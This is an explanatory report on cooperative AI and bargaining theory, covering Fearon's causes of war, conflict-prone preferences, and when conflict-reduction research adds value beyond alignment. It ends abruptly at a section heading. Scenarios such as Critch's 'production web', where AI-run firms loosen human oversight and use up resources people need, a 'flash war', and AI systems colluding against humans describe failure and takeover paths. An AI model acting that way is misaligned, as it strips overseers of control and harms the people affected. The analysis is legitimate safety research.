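# Technical work to reduce conflict between AI systems: when it changes the outcome of bargaining

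## Bargaining theory, costly conflict and what cooperative AI changes

Technical work to reduce conflict between AI systems is a branch of AI safety research. It studies bargaining between AI agents, and how to design and train agents that can settle disputes without war, sabotage, broken agreements or carrying out threats. Its basic concepts come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from political scientists' attempts to explain war. Much of the work belongs to a field that took the name *cooperative AI* in 2020. Its effect depends on whether capable agents would avoid conflict unaided and whether ordinary AI alignment work would prevent it anyway.

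In this literature, an AI agent is a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, and its *principal* is the person, firm or state it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. They add that two agents can do exactly what their principals want and still fight if the principals' interests diverge.

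### A dispute over 100 units

Two AI agents, A and B, act for different principals and dispute 100 units of a divisible good, such as money or computing capacity. Either can start a fight, and the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. The total is 70 rather than 100 because the fight destroys 30 units.

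Both sides do better with a peaceful split of 60 to A and 40 to B than by fighting. Economists call the change from fighting to this split a *Pareto improvement*, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement, and it includes every split that hands out all 100 units. *Costly conflict* is an outcome for which some feasible alternative would have been better for every party. The fight between A and B meets this definition because A gains from any share above 45 and B gains if A's share is below 75. The splits that give A between 45 and 75 form the *bargaining range*.

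Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, derived the range in general form for two states. Count the whole good as 1, write p for A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B for the two sides' costs, and let x be A's share in a settlement. Fighting gives A an expected p − c_A, so A prefers any settlement with x > p − c_A. Fighting gives B an expected 1 − p − c_B, so B prefers any settlement with 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x < p + c_B. The bargaining range is therefore

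[p − c_A, p + c_B],

with one side indifferent at each end. Its length is c_A + c_B. The odds of victory fix where the range sits, and the costs of fighting fix how wide it is. The costs here are relative to the value of the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have a wide range even if neither expects much damage.

The result needs three assumptions. First, there is a single true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the good can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range. Third, the parties are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning they like a sure half at least as much as an even gamble on all or nothing. Risk aversion widens the range. If each side values a share s at √s, and a fight is still worth 0.45 and 0.25 to them on that scale, the range runs from about 20 to about 94.

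To explain why rational agents fight, we have to identify what keeps them from reaching a deal inside the range beforehand. A's expected profit from fighting isn't enough, because the fight is worth 45 to A and 60 was available without it. Fearon makes the same point about the familiar claim that states fight because no higher authority stops them. The absence of a world police force explains why states *can* fight, but not why they would choose an option that both know will harm them.

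In a *game*, each player picks a *strategy*, and the combination of strategies determines everyone's payoff. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose A and B each name a demand at the same moment. They receive what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and fight otherwise. A demanding 60 and B demanding 40 is an equilibrium, because asking for more would trigger a fight and asking for less would yield less. The same is true of 50 and 50, and of 74 and 26. Both players demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, because neither can then prevent the fight except by demanding nothing. Players can therefore be in equilibrium and still fight, and the equilibria without a fight can divide the gains in different ways.

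An agent makes a *credible commitment* when it binds itself to a promise or threat and others have good reason to believe it will follow through. Suppose A announces that it will fight unless it gets 74. If B believes this, B should give in, since it would get 26 by conceding and 25 by fighting. But if B holds out for 40, A will back down, because 60 is better than the 45 it would get by fighting. The threat works only if A can bind itself in advance. Commitments can also be *conditional*, meaning that what one side commits to depends on what the other has committed to.

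Three small games recur throughout this literature. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives them these payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −2 each | Both defect |
| Chicken | 0 each | −1 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | −10 each | One cooperates, the other defects |
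| Stag Hunt | 3 each | 0 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 1 each | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both get −2 when they could have got −1 each by cooperating. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one equilibrium, each drives straight with probability 0.1, so they crash one time in a hundred. In Stag Hunt, both players do best when both cooperate, so they only need to trust each other to try it.

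### Why rational agents might fight anyway

Fearon accepted two explanations of war between rational states, private information and the inability to commit. He found a third, indivisible stakes, less convincing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) adapted his list to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts. The post on causes, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds miscoordination and treats preferences for conflict separately.

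**Private information.** Suppose A does not know what a fight would cost B. A thinks the cost is 15 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, and A can make one final demand. Demanding 65 is safe, because a B with the low cost would get 35 whether it fought or accepted, and can be assumed to accept. Demanding 75 gives A 75 if B's cost is high and a fight worth 45 to A if it is low, which averages 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69. A therefore demands 75 and accepts a 20% chance of a fight that both would rather have avoided. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions and provided A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

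B could announce that its cost is low, but a B with the high cost would make the same announcement, since a B that passes for tough gets 35 instead of 25. Fearon shows that when announcements cost nothing, and A does not choose its demands at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Costly signals such as mobilising troops carry more information, because a less resolute state would be reluctant to send them, but they can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

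Disagreement about who would win has the same cause. If B put its own chances at 0.8, it would demand at least 65 while A demanded at least 45, and no split of 100 would satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so when they disagree, one side must know something that it cannot or will not show. Japan, for example, could hardly have revealed its war plans without making them less effective.

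**Inability to commit.** Sometimes both sides know everything and still cannot trust a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A will then keep the peace only if it gets more than 80 − 15 = 65, and B only if it gets more than 60 − 15 = 45. Together they need 110, but only 100 is available. Some splits are still better for both sides than war, but under each of them at least one side would gain by striking first. In general, no self-enforcing peace exists once the first-strike advantage (here 80 − 40 = 40) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (here 30). Fearon doubted that real advantages are often this large and thought that they mostly narrow the range of peaceful splits. If the chances were 0.7 and 0.5 instead, A's share could still lie anywhere between 55 and 65.

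Shifting power creates a similar problem, and Fearon thought it historically more important. Let the parties divide the good afresh in every period, with A making the demands, and let A's chance of winning rise from p₁ now to p₂ for ever after. A would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing holds it to that promise. If both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, B does better to attack at once whenever

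δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

With p₁ = 0.6, c_B = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, a rise to about 0.67 is enough. The threshold is so low because B would bear the cost of war once, but would have to accept worse peace terms forever if it waited. B can therefore have reason to fight even if it does not fear an attack by A. The same logic applies when the disputed good is a source of power. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

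Some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, may be indivisible. Fearon found indivisibility a logically sound but weak explanation for war, because parties can usually compensate each other, link several issues or draw lots. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, far better than a fight. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a version in which both sides trust a war simulator and let one run of it decide. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight is still worth 25 to it, so the lottery needs a commitment to honour the result. For this kind of reason, Powell (2006) concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton's post is not quite consistent in how it classifies indivisibility. It discusses the holy-site lottery under commitment, but a footnote describes war over indivisible stakes as not inefficient at all,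 and the appendix lists indivisibility without the ability to randomise as a separate cause.

**Miscoordination** can cause conflict even when peaceful equilibria exist, because the parties can wrongly predict each other's strategies. Suppose A can commit to demanding either 70 or 50, B can commit to demanding either 50 or 30, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If A demands 50, it is sure to get 50. If A demands 70, it gets 70 if B has committed to 30, and 45 if B has committed to 50. Demanding 70 is therefore better on average if A thinks B is more than 20 per cent likely to have committed to 30. The arithmetic for B gives the same threshold. If each agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other will make the lower demand, both will make the higher one, and their incompatible demands of 70 and 50 will lead to a fight.

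Fearon set aside coordination failure as a cause of conflict because he thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk would fail to find the efficient solution if coordination were their only problem. His argument is persuasive for Stag Hunt, where everyone wants the same outcome, but much less so for incompatible demands, where each side gains if only the other backs down. Fearon and Clifton differ on this cause because Fearon assumes that the parties reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists, while Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

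*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" in a different sense, only for agents with identical goals. It reports an experiment with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. One had learned the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other an Indian convention of moving left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. From here on, this report uses Clifton's sense of the term, which covers agents with partly opposed goals.

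**Some preferences make agents more willing to fight.** A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains. If A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, A refuses anything below 55 and B refuses to let A have more than 65, which cuts the range of acceptable settlements from 30 units to 10. If each subtracts the other's full payoff, only the 60–40 split remains. A taste for risk can eliminate the range entirely. If each side values a share s at s², and a fight is still worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, A demands at least 67 and B at least 50, which together exceed the 100 units available. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish for ever than accept any settlement but their favourite. He thinks the extreme cases, in which an agent loses nothing by fighting, are unlikely. Milder versions matter because a narrower range leaves less margin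 for the errors, bluffs and temptations behind the other causes of conflict.

### How complete the list is

Clifton argues by elimination that there are few possible reasons for expected-utility maximisers to fight. Their preferences may be the reason, if no outcome exists that they all prefer to conflict, and the conflict is then not costly in the technical sense. Otherwise, something must block a deal they would all prefer. When players have full information, a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that if they can make conditional commitments and randomise jointly, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. If such a game has no peaceful equilibrium, the players must therefore lack either the commitments or the joint randomisation. Private information can also rule out efficient equilibria, but only if the agents cannot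 disclose it on condition that the other side commits to an agreement in return. These are all the cases in which peace is not an equilibrium. Even when it is one, agents can miss it by guessing wrong about each other.

Clifton allows for two exceptions. Agents might correctly expect each other to play an inefficient equilibrium, as when A and B both demand 100. Or an agent might rule out every cooperative strategy because it suspects its counterpart punishes cooperators. Clifton considers both implausible, though minimal rationality does not exclude them.

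The argument is informal, but its steps look sound for the agents it describes. It is less clear whether real AI systems are such agents. Clifton warned in a 2020 research agenda that systems with humans in the loop, or systems shaped by evolutionary training, may act on a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures well. Fearon had a similar worry about statesmen. If private information about military strength were a common cause of war, leaders should grow more pessimistic about winning when an adversary stands firm. He knew of no clear instance of this, and errors of judgement may matter more than private information.

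When language models fail to cooperate, the evidence does not show whether they lacked a way to bind one another or misjudged the resource they shared. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested sustained the resource only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are now far behind the best, and the survival rate alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

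Another limitation is that classing a conflict as inefficient does not indicate how much is lost. A court case that wastes a week of lawyers' fees and a war that destroys a civilisation both count as costly conflict, and the taxonomy of causes does not identify which cause leads to the worst outcomes.

### What a designer of agents can change

Fearon's model takes as given what the parties know, what they want and whether they can make binding commitments. This is reasonable for states, since a foreign minister cannot inspect a colleague's mind or rewrite a nation's preferences before a summit. Someone who builds an AI agent has more freedom to change them. According to Clifton's 2020 agenda, machine intelligence may alter the ability to make credible commitments, to modify oneself or create successors, and to model other agents.

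Software has properties that make these changes concrete. Another party can in principle read an agent's code to check a promise or a threat. An agent can copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy. Two agents can jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. A principal who delegates to an agent also chooses the agent's goals, which can differ from the principal's own. Finally, training shapes dispositions such as vengefulness that political scientists can only observe.

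| Cause of conflict | What the classical model holds fixed | What a designer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each side alone knows its costs and strength, and free announcements carry no weight | Make agents inspectable; let copies examine each other and report only what a deal requires |
| Inability to commit | No authority enforces agreements, and neither side can bind its future conduct | Let agents read one another's programs; delegate enforcement to contracts or a joint successor |
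| Indivisible stakes | The good cannot be shared, and a loser may reject a lottery | Provide a trusted lottery or simulated contest, with a binding promise to accept the result |
| Miscoordination | Each side picks its demands under uncertainty about the other's | Train caution about commitments; add fallback procedures for when demands clash |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Spite, appetite for risk and unforgivingness are simply given | Avoid training environments that reward them; test for them before deployment |

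The most serious limit on this freedom is that each designer controls only one of the agents. Suppose B's agent is flexible and will take any deal better than fighting. A's designer then does well to build an agent that cannot accept less than 70, because B will settle for 30 and A's principal collects 10 more than under a 60–40 split. B's designer can reason the same way and build an agent that insists on 50. The designers are thus playing a larger game with the same temptations as the original one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that methods that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that modify the agents' objectives, are unlikely to help when self-interested companies build their agents independently.

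Partial improvements can also backfire. If A becomes better at binding itself, both its promises and its threats become more credible. Clifton warns that perfect commitment and disclosure might remove the first two causes in the table, but that a modest step toward them might increase the losses, because agents would make bolder threats and end up carrying out more of them. He bases this on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he worked, so the size of the effect is unknown. The direction is plausible enough that "more credible" and "more peaceful" should count as separate goals.

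### Cooperative capabilities and kindness

Most work on cooperative AI aims to improve *cooperative capabilities*, the abilities that let an agent avoid conflict that it would itself consider costly, without changing its preferences. They include the ability to prove what a fight would cost, to bind itself to a treaty and to foresee that two sets of demands will be incompatible. Clifton and colleagues say explicitly that the goal is not to make agents prosocial.

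The running example shows why the distinction matters to whoever pays for the agent. If A is made kind, so that it adds half of B's payoff to its own, it will accept any share above 15 rather than fight. This widens the range considerably, and a B that knows this and bargains hard can take nearly 85. A's principal is then left with about 15, compared with 45 from fighting. If A instead stays selfish and both agents get a reliable way to prove their costs and odds, both principals do better than by fighting, provided the agents settle strictly inside the original range. A self-interested firm or state therefore has reason to install the proving technology and to refuse the kindness, at least while its rivals stay selfish.

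If A's principal could make its agent kind on the verified condition that B's principal did the same, each might agree. Clifton and colleagues count this as an improvement in the principals' cooperative capabilities, because the principals have become better able to make the exchange binding. Removing spite, by contrast, changes preferences. The sequence includes it among the technical ways to reduce conflict but keeps it separate from cooperative AI proper.

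*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) draws a related distinction between cooperative AI and alignment. It describes alignment as "vertical" coordination, in which a human has authority over a machine and the task is to give the machine the goals the human intends. Cooperative AI is mainly "horizontal" coordination among several principals, whose preferences all count and are taken as given. Even if A and B are both perfectly aligned, they can still destroy 30 of the 100 units.

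### The research agendas

Clifton's January 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton expected the losses from failed bargaining to grow as the parties became more powerful. The agenda starts from Fearon's explanations, and its technical sections cover credibility, peaceful bargaining strategies, how existing machine-learning systems behave in groups, and the foundations of rational choice.

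*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Waterloo, followed in December 2020. It covered a much wider range of problems, from self-driving cars at a junction to pandemic preparedness. It defined cooperative AI as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and sorted the necessary capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding and communication address failures of information. Commitment addresses the temptation to renege, and here Dafoe and colleagues cite Fearon and Powell. Institutions such as norms, courts and reputation systems provide the social structure that the other capabilities often need.

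Dafoe and colleagues argued, in part, that AI research had focused on the wrong games. Its celebrated successes in chess, Go and two-player poker were all in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to bargain over. In a rough keyword analysis, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. They also acknowledged that their own proposal could do harm. Better cooperation among some parties can hurt those left out, as when firms collude on prices, and skill at making promises is hard to separate from skill at coercion.

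In September 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni turned from the question of what to study to the question of when that research would make a difference. Conitzer and Oesterheld published another research agenda in 2023, which Hammond and colleagues cite among the works on new forms of credible commitment and mutual transparency between AI systems. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, 44 researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is broader than any of these. It defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents with mixed motives, which includes overfishing a lake as well as war. It also covers collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not.

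Researchers had trained simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to pay one another for cooperation or to influence how their opponents learn. As of February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found no real transfer of these techniques to agents built on language models, and many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency were still purely theoretical.

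## The conditions under which work on conflict changes outcomes

Changing what agents know, want and promise prevents no conflict if the agents would have kept the peace anyway. Clifton and colleagues begin their sequence with this problem. Work aimed specifically at conflict competes with general research on alignment and capabilities, either of which might prevent the same conflicts as a by-product. Clifton and colleagues therefore look for conditions that must hold for conflict-specific work to prevent additional conflicts.

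The work considered here is all technical. It includes improving cooperative capabilities, removing conflict-prone preferences, and helping AI systems understand what their principals want from a negotiation. People often make the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that whatever the other side gains, they must lose. Suppose the 100 units that A and B dispute are half computing time and half data, and that A's principal mainly needs the computing time while B's mainly needs the data. If A's principal assumes that B wants both equally, it may insist on half of each and overlook a trade that suits both sides. An agent trained on that principal's approval could learn the same mistake, unless the training method corrects for it.

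### Two conditions and how each can hold

An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its overseers want. According to Clifton and colleagues, conflict-specific work can make a difference only if both of these conditions hold:

1. AI agents will not always avoid materially costly conflict, because
   - the conflict is not costly by the agents' own standards, or
   - agents capable of starting a costly conflict are not always capable of avoiding it.
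2. Intent alignment does not make the work redundant, because
   - aligned agents can still get into conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection, or
   - designers can make conflict less likely even among agents that are not aligned.

"Materially costly" here means costly by human standards, like the 30 units that a fight between A and B destroys. The list is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to trace how a failure could come about. At the top is the claim that conflict-specific work makes a difference. An AND gate joins the two numbered conditions, so the claim fails if either of them does. Under each condition is an OR gate, so one of its two reasons is enough. (The caption to the published diagram has agents that "will be able to avoid costly conflict", but the text makes clear that a "not" is missing.)

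**Conflict can leave the agents no worse off.** Suppose training has made A and B so spiteful that each subtracts 1.5 times the other's payoff from its own. A then refuses anything below 63 units, and B refuses to let A have more than 57, so no split suits both agents better than fighting. Their principals still lose 30 units if they fight.

**Insufficient capabilities.** Selfish agents can still fight because of private information, as when A risks a high demand without knowing what a fight would cost B. To avoid the fight, B needs a way to prove its costs, which it may lack even if both agents are able to fight. Allan Dafoe named the opposing view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. A 2026 conference paper, *Position: Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, disputes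 this kind of optimism, arguing that cooperation depends on how several agents adapt to one another, so making one agent better at solving fixed problems cannot guarantee it.

**Intent alignment alone isn't always sufficient to prevent conflict.** Suppose both agents are intent-aligned, and each principal has asked for the best terms available. The agents can still commit to incompatible demands of 70 and 50, and the fight that follows leaves both principals worse off than a 60–40 split. Clifton and colleagues therefore ask whether alignment is sufficient *together with* the capabilities that aligned systems would very likely have. If those include enough foresight to warn the principals about the clash, alignment may be sufficient after all.

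**Work to reduce conflict may be useful even if alignment fails.** Suppose A and B have acquired goals that nobody intended, and that training also rewarded each for beating the other. That could make them spiteful enough to shrink the bargaining range from 30 units to 10. Without that reward, they would still be misaligned, but they would have the full 30 units in which to reach a settlement. Clifton and colleagues think this could matter even after an unrecoverable catastrophe, because preventing conflict could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. Their argument will therefore matter most to people who prioritize preventing extreme suffering.

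The condition about alignment implies the condition about avoidance, so the two are less independent than the diagram suggests. If aligned agents can still fight, or if designers can reduce the risk of a fight among misaligned ones, then some agents would not have avoided conflict by themselves. Keeping the conditions separate is still useful because they address different objections. Some people expect capable agents to avoid conflict on their own whatever their goals, while others expect peace only if alignment succeeds.

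### Conflict that no principal would endorse

The comparison with alignment concerns only *unendorsed conflict*. Clifton and colleagues define this as conflict caused by AI systems that results from a sequence of decisions none of their human principals would endorse after appropriate reflection. The clash between demands of 70 and 50 is an example if neither principal would have approved those commitments after thinking them through.

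Without this restriction, the comparison would be unfair to alignment. If a head of state orders an unjustified attack and an aligned agent carries it out, the war happens even though alignment worked as intended. Counting that war as a failure of alignment would make alignment look insufficient, but better bargaining software would not have stopped it either, because neither kind of research tries to change what the overseers want.

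The definition depends heavily on the phrase "an appropriate process of reflection", which Clifton and colleagues admit is vague. It leaves open how long the principals get to think, what information they have, and who decides when they have thought enough. Clifton and colleagues keep the concept because without it they find it hard to separate what technical changes can achieve from what depends on human motives. They try to use examples that principals would obviously reject on reflection, even if they had approved at the time. A leader who agrees to an ultimatum during a crisis on an overconfident agent's advice might be such a case.

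Conflicts that result from gambles are harder to classify. When A does not know B's costs, A's riskier demand yields more on average than its safe one, so A's principal could still endorse the riskier demand after long reflection. If a fight follows, it is costly in the technical sense, but one principal endorsed the decision that led to it. Whether the fight counts as unendorsed depends on how far back the sequence of decisions goes. If the sequence includes an earlier failure to give B a way to prove its costs, both principals might reject it. On a narrower reading, the definition excludes many conflicts caused by private information, and the comparison then understates what better disclosure could achieve.

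### When the principals want to fight

If the principals themselves want the conflict, the remedies are political, such as laws, treaties and limits on who may command powerful systems. Clifton and colleagues leave governance outside their scope, but the essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* treats disagreements between people as the central problem. It argues that people want incompatible things, so agents that faithfully serve them will have incompatible intentions and will act too quickly for existing human procedures to settle the disputes. It concludes that people must make the final settlement through democratic procedures, because no AI system has the consent of everyone affected.

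This argument is strongest on legitimacy. A deal between A and B gives a third group no reason to accept it if neither A nor B represents that group. The argument is weaker as a prediction that conflicts will spiral out of control, since incompatible aims do not by themselves lead to war when there is a bargaining range. Political and technical work are also hard to separate. For instance, a treaty that lets states inspect one another's agents is useless without a reliable way to inspect them.

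### An illustrative calculation

Clifton and colleagues claim only that the conditions show conflict-specific work *could* make a difference, and they think few people who doubt the value of the work would deny this possibility. In their view, the real disagreements are about how likely and how large various conflicts are, how much alignment designers need in order to intervene, and how well particular methods work. They compare their analysis to early writing on misaligned AI, such as the book *Superintelligence*, which first had to establish that misalignment was possible. They also assume without argument that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to deserve attention.

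A simple model shows how these quantities fit together. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration:

- S = 0.2 is the chance of a situation in which AI agents could start a catastrophic conflict.
- U = 0.1 is the chance that neither the agents' capabilities nor alignment resolves such a situation.
- D = 0.3 is the chance that the parties adopt some conflict-reducing method.
- E = 0.25 is the share of otherwise unresolved conflicts that the method prevents once they adopt it.
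- h = 0.01 is the chance that the method backfires and causes a conflict in a situation that would have ended peacefully.

Without the method, the chance of conflict is S × U, or 2 per cent. The method prevents S × U × D × E = 0.15 percentage points of this. It also adds S × (1 − U) × D × h = 0.054 percentage points by backfiring. The net reduction is therefore

S × D × [U × E − (1 − U) × h] = 0.096 percentage points,

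or about one chance in a thousand. S and D stand outside the brackets, so they affect how much the method matters but not whether it helps or harms. U has a much larger effect:

| Chance that a situation stays unresolved (U) | Conflict prevented (percentage points) | Conflict caused (percentage points) | Net reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.059 | −0.044 |
| 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
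| 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.042 | 0.408 |

The method does more harm than good if capable or aligned agents would settle 99 per cent of these situations anyway, but it is about four times as valuable as in the original estimate if they would settle only 70 per cent. Doubling E from 0.25 has almost the same effect as doubling U from 0.1. But E can rise at most fourfold, while estimates of U could range from almost zero, for someone who expects alignment to solve the problem, to above one half, for a pessimist.

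Backfire matters so much because it can happen in every situation that would have ended peacefully, and in this example those are nine times as common as the others. With U at 0.1, the method becomes harmful once h exceeds about 2.8 per cent. A method that makes threats more credible could plausibly push h above that level. Better cooperation might also help AI systems collude against humans. Clifton and colleagues leave collusion out of their scope but say an overall assessment should include it. Counting it here would raise the standard a method has to meet.

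Nobody knows h for any real method. If the plausible values run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the net effect could be positive or negative, and a single best guess would not show that. The model also treats all conflicts as equally bad. If a method prevents the worst conflicts and occasionally causes a minor one, it could be worth adopting even if it increases the total number of conflicts.

### Whether alignment work is a better investment

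The same model allows a rough comparison with alignment research. Suppose that alignment has an even chance of success, and that U is 5 per cent if it succeeds and 15 per cent if it fails, which gives the same average of 10 per cent. Raising the chance of successful alignment by one percentage point then reduces the chance of conflict by 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.02 percentage points. The conflict-reducing method therefore reduces the chance of conflict by about as much as a five-point increase in the chance of successful alignment. But this comparison leaves out the other disasters that alignment would prevent. The choice between the two kinds of work depends on how much one more researcher could contribute to each.

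Researchers had already debated this choice in 2021. That March, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a story about companies that hand their management over to AI systems. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster, until they form a self-sufficient "production web" and use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Critch blames much of this on failed bargaining. Each board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement, so each tells its own system to consult it less often. Critch argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their own systems do what they want, so an additional researcher worried about extinction would do more good by working on cooperation than on alignment.

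Critics commented on the post that these stories are about misaligned systems. An aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading and would not let the shareholders starve. They also doubted that commercial pressure would solve alignment, since many companies would be happy with a system that only appeared to do a good job. Few people were working on alignment, so each newcomer could make a large proportional difference. One critic added that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers, who are few enough to reach a deal and strong enough to enforce it. On this view, reasonably good alignment would eliminate most of the risk, and aligned systems could do the remaining research on cooperation themselves.

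Critch responded that alignment is a matter of degree. A system may loosen human control a little at a time, while its board approves each step because of what competitors are doing. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a race between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction, and at most about 3 per cent to a single power taking over the world.

Another participant described a "flash war" that resembles the clash of demands between A and B. Political leaders delegate military decisions to systems that are mostly aligned but not very good at making them. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments in good faith, the leaders agree, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it. A critic objected that any AI with such authority should be able to foresee the danger and report it. The participant answered that leaders might see a system succeed in other areas and wrongly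 assume that it is also good at bargaining. Checking whether it is could require tools from research on cooperation.

Some of the disagreement was about which research on cooperation is useful. Critics doubted the value of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents train in a shared environment, and preferred work on how existing people and institutions coordinate. Critch thought technical work could help human institutions too, giving the example of smart contracts, agreements that run as software on a blockchain.

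The critics are more convincing about the production web than about the flash war. The production web requires both misaligned systems and failed bargaining, so solving either problem would make it much less likely, and it is no special reason to start with bargaining. In the flash war, the systems are trying to do what their principals want, and one of the critics agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. The critics' case therefore depends on aligned systems detecting and reporting when they bargain badly, and on leaders heeding those reports.

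Clifton and colleagues tentatively favour two lines of research. One would help the overseers of aligned systems avoid catastrophic, irreversible bargaining decisions. The other would study how agents come to have conflict-prone preferences, in the hope of preventing them even in systems that turn out misaligned. They acknowledge that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and ask only that work on these two lines receive some share of AI safety effort.

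## Whether capable agents avoid costly conflict unaided

States often fight because they cannot prove what they know or bind themselves to future actions, and software may be able to do both. Dai (2008) made an early version of this argument in *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post from July 2008 that compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working for the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to serve them both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a merger in which AIs combine their utility functions, which score how much an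 agent values each outcome.

### The case that advanced agents would settle

In the first-strike example, A and B could each gain so much by attacking first that they needed 110 units between them to keep the peace, but there were only 100 to divide. If both handed their weapons to a jointly built successor that enforced the agreed split, neither could attack first and the problem would disappear. Inspecting copies of each other could similarly help agents whose private information prevents a deal.

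Allan Dafoe's "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is an extreme form of this reasoning. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if AGIs become good enough at cooperation to solve even global coordination problems, people can concentrate on making AGI safe and aligned and leave the rest to the AGIs. Dafoe does not take the hypothesis for granted. The most convincing way he knows for AIs to achieve such cooperation, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is for two AIs to build a third, verify that it has no hidden bias toward either side, and give it power.

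The essay *Freeing Thucydides* applies the idea to rival powers. No global institution has ever been trustworthy enough to hold the force needed to punish states that break agreements. AI systems that control weapons might offer stronger guarantees of following fixed rules than any human institution can. The essay concedes that a rival could sabotage a jointly trained successor and that every verification method itself needs verifying, but argues that an agreement needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative.

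In the running example, suppose A and B agree to a 60–40 split, but A fears that B has secretly rigged the successor to leave A with nothing. If A would lose 15 units by fighting, fighting is worth 45 to A, so A prefers the deal as long as the chance of sabotage is below 25 per cent. If A would lose only 2 units, fighting is worth 58, and A would reject the deal once the chance of sabotage passed about 3 per cent. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for wars that would ruin both sides, and much weaker for quick attacks that do the attacker little harm.

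### Why the tools might arrive late or go unused

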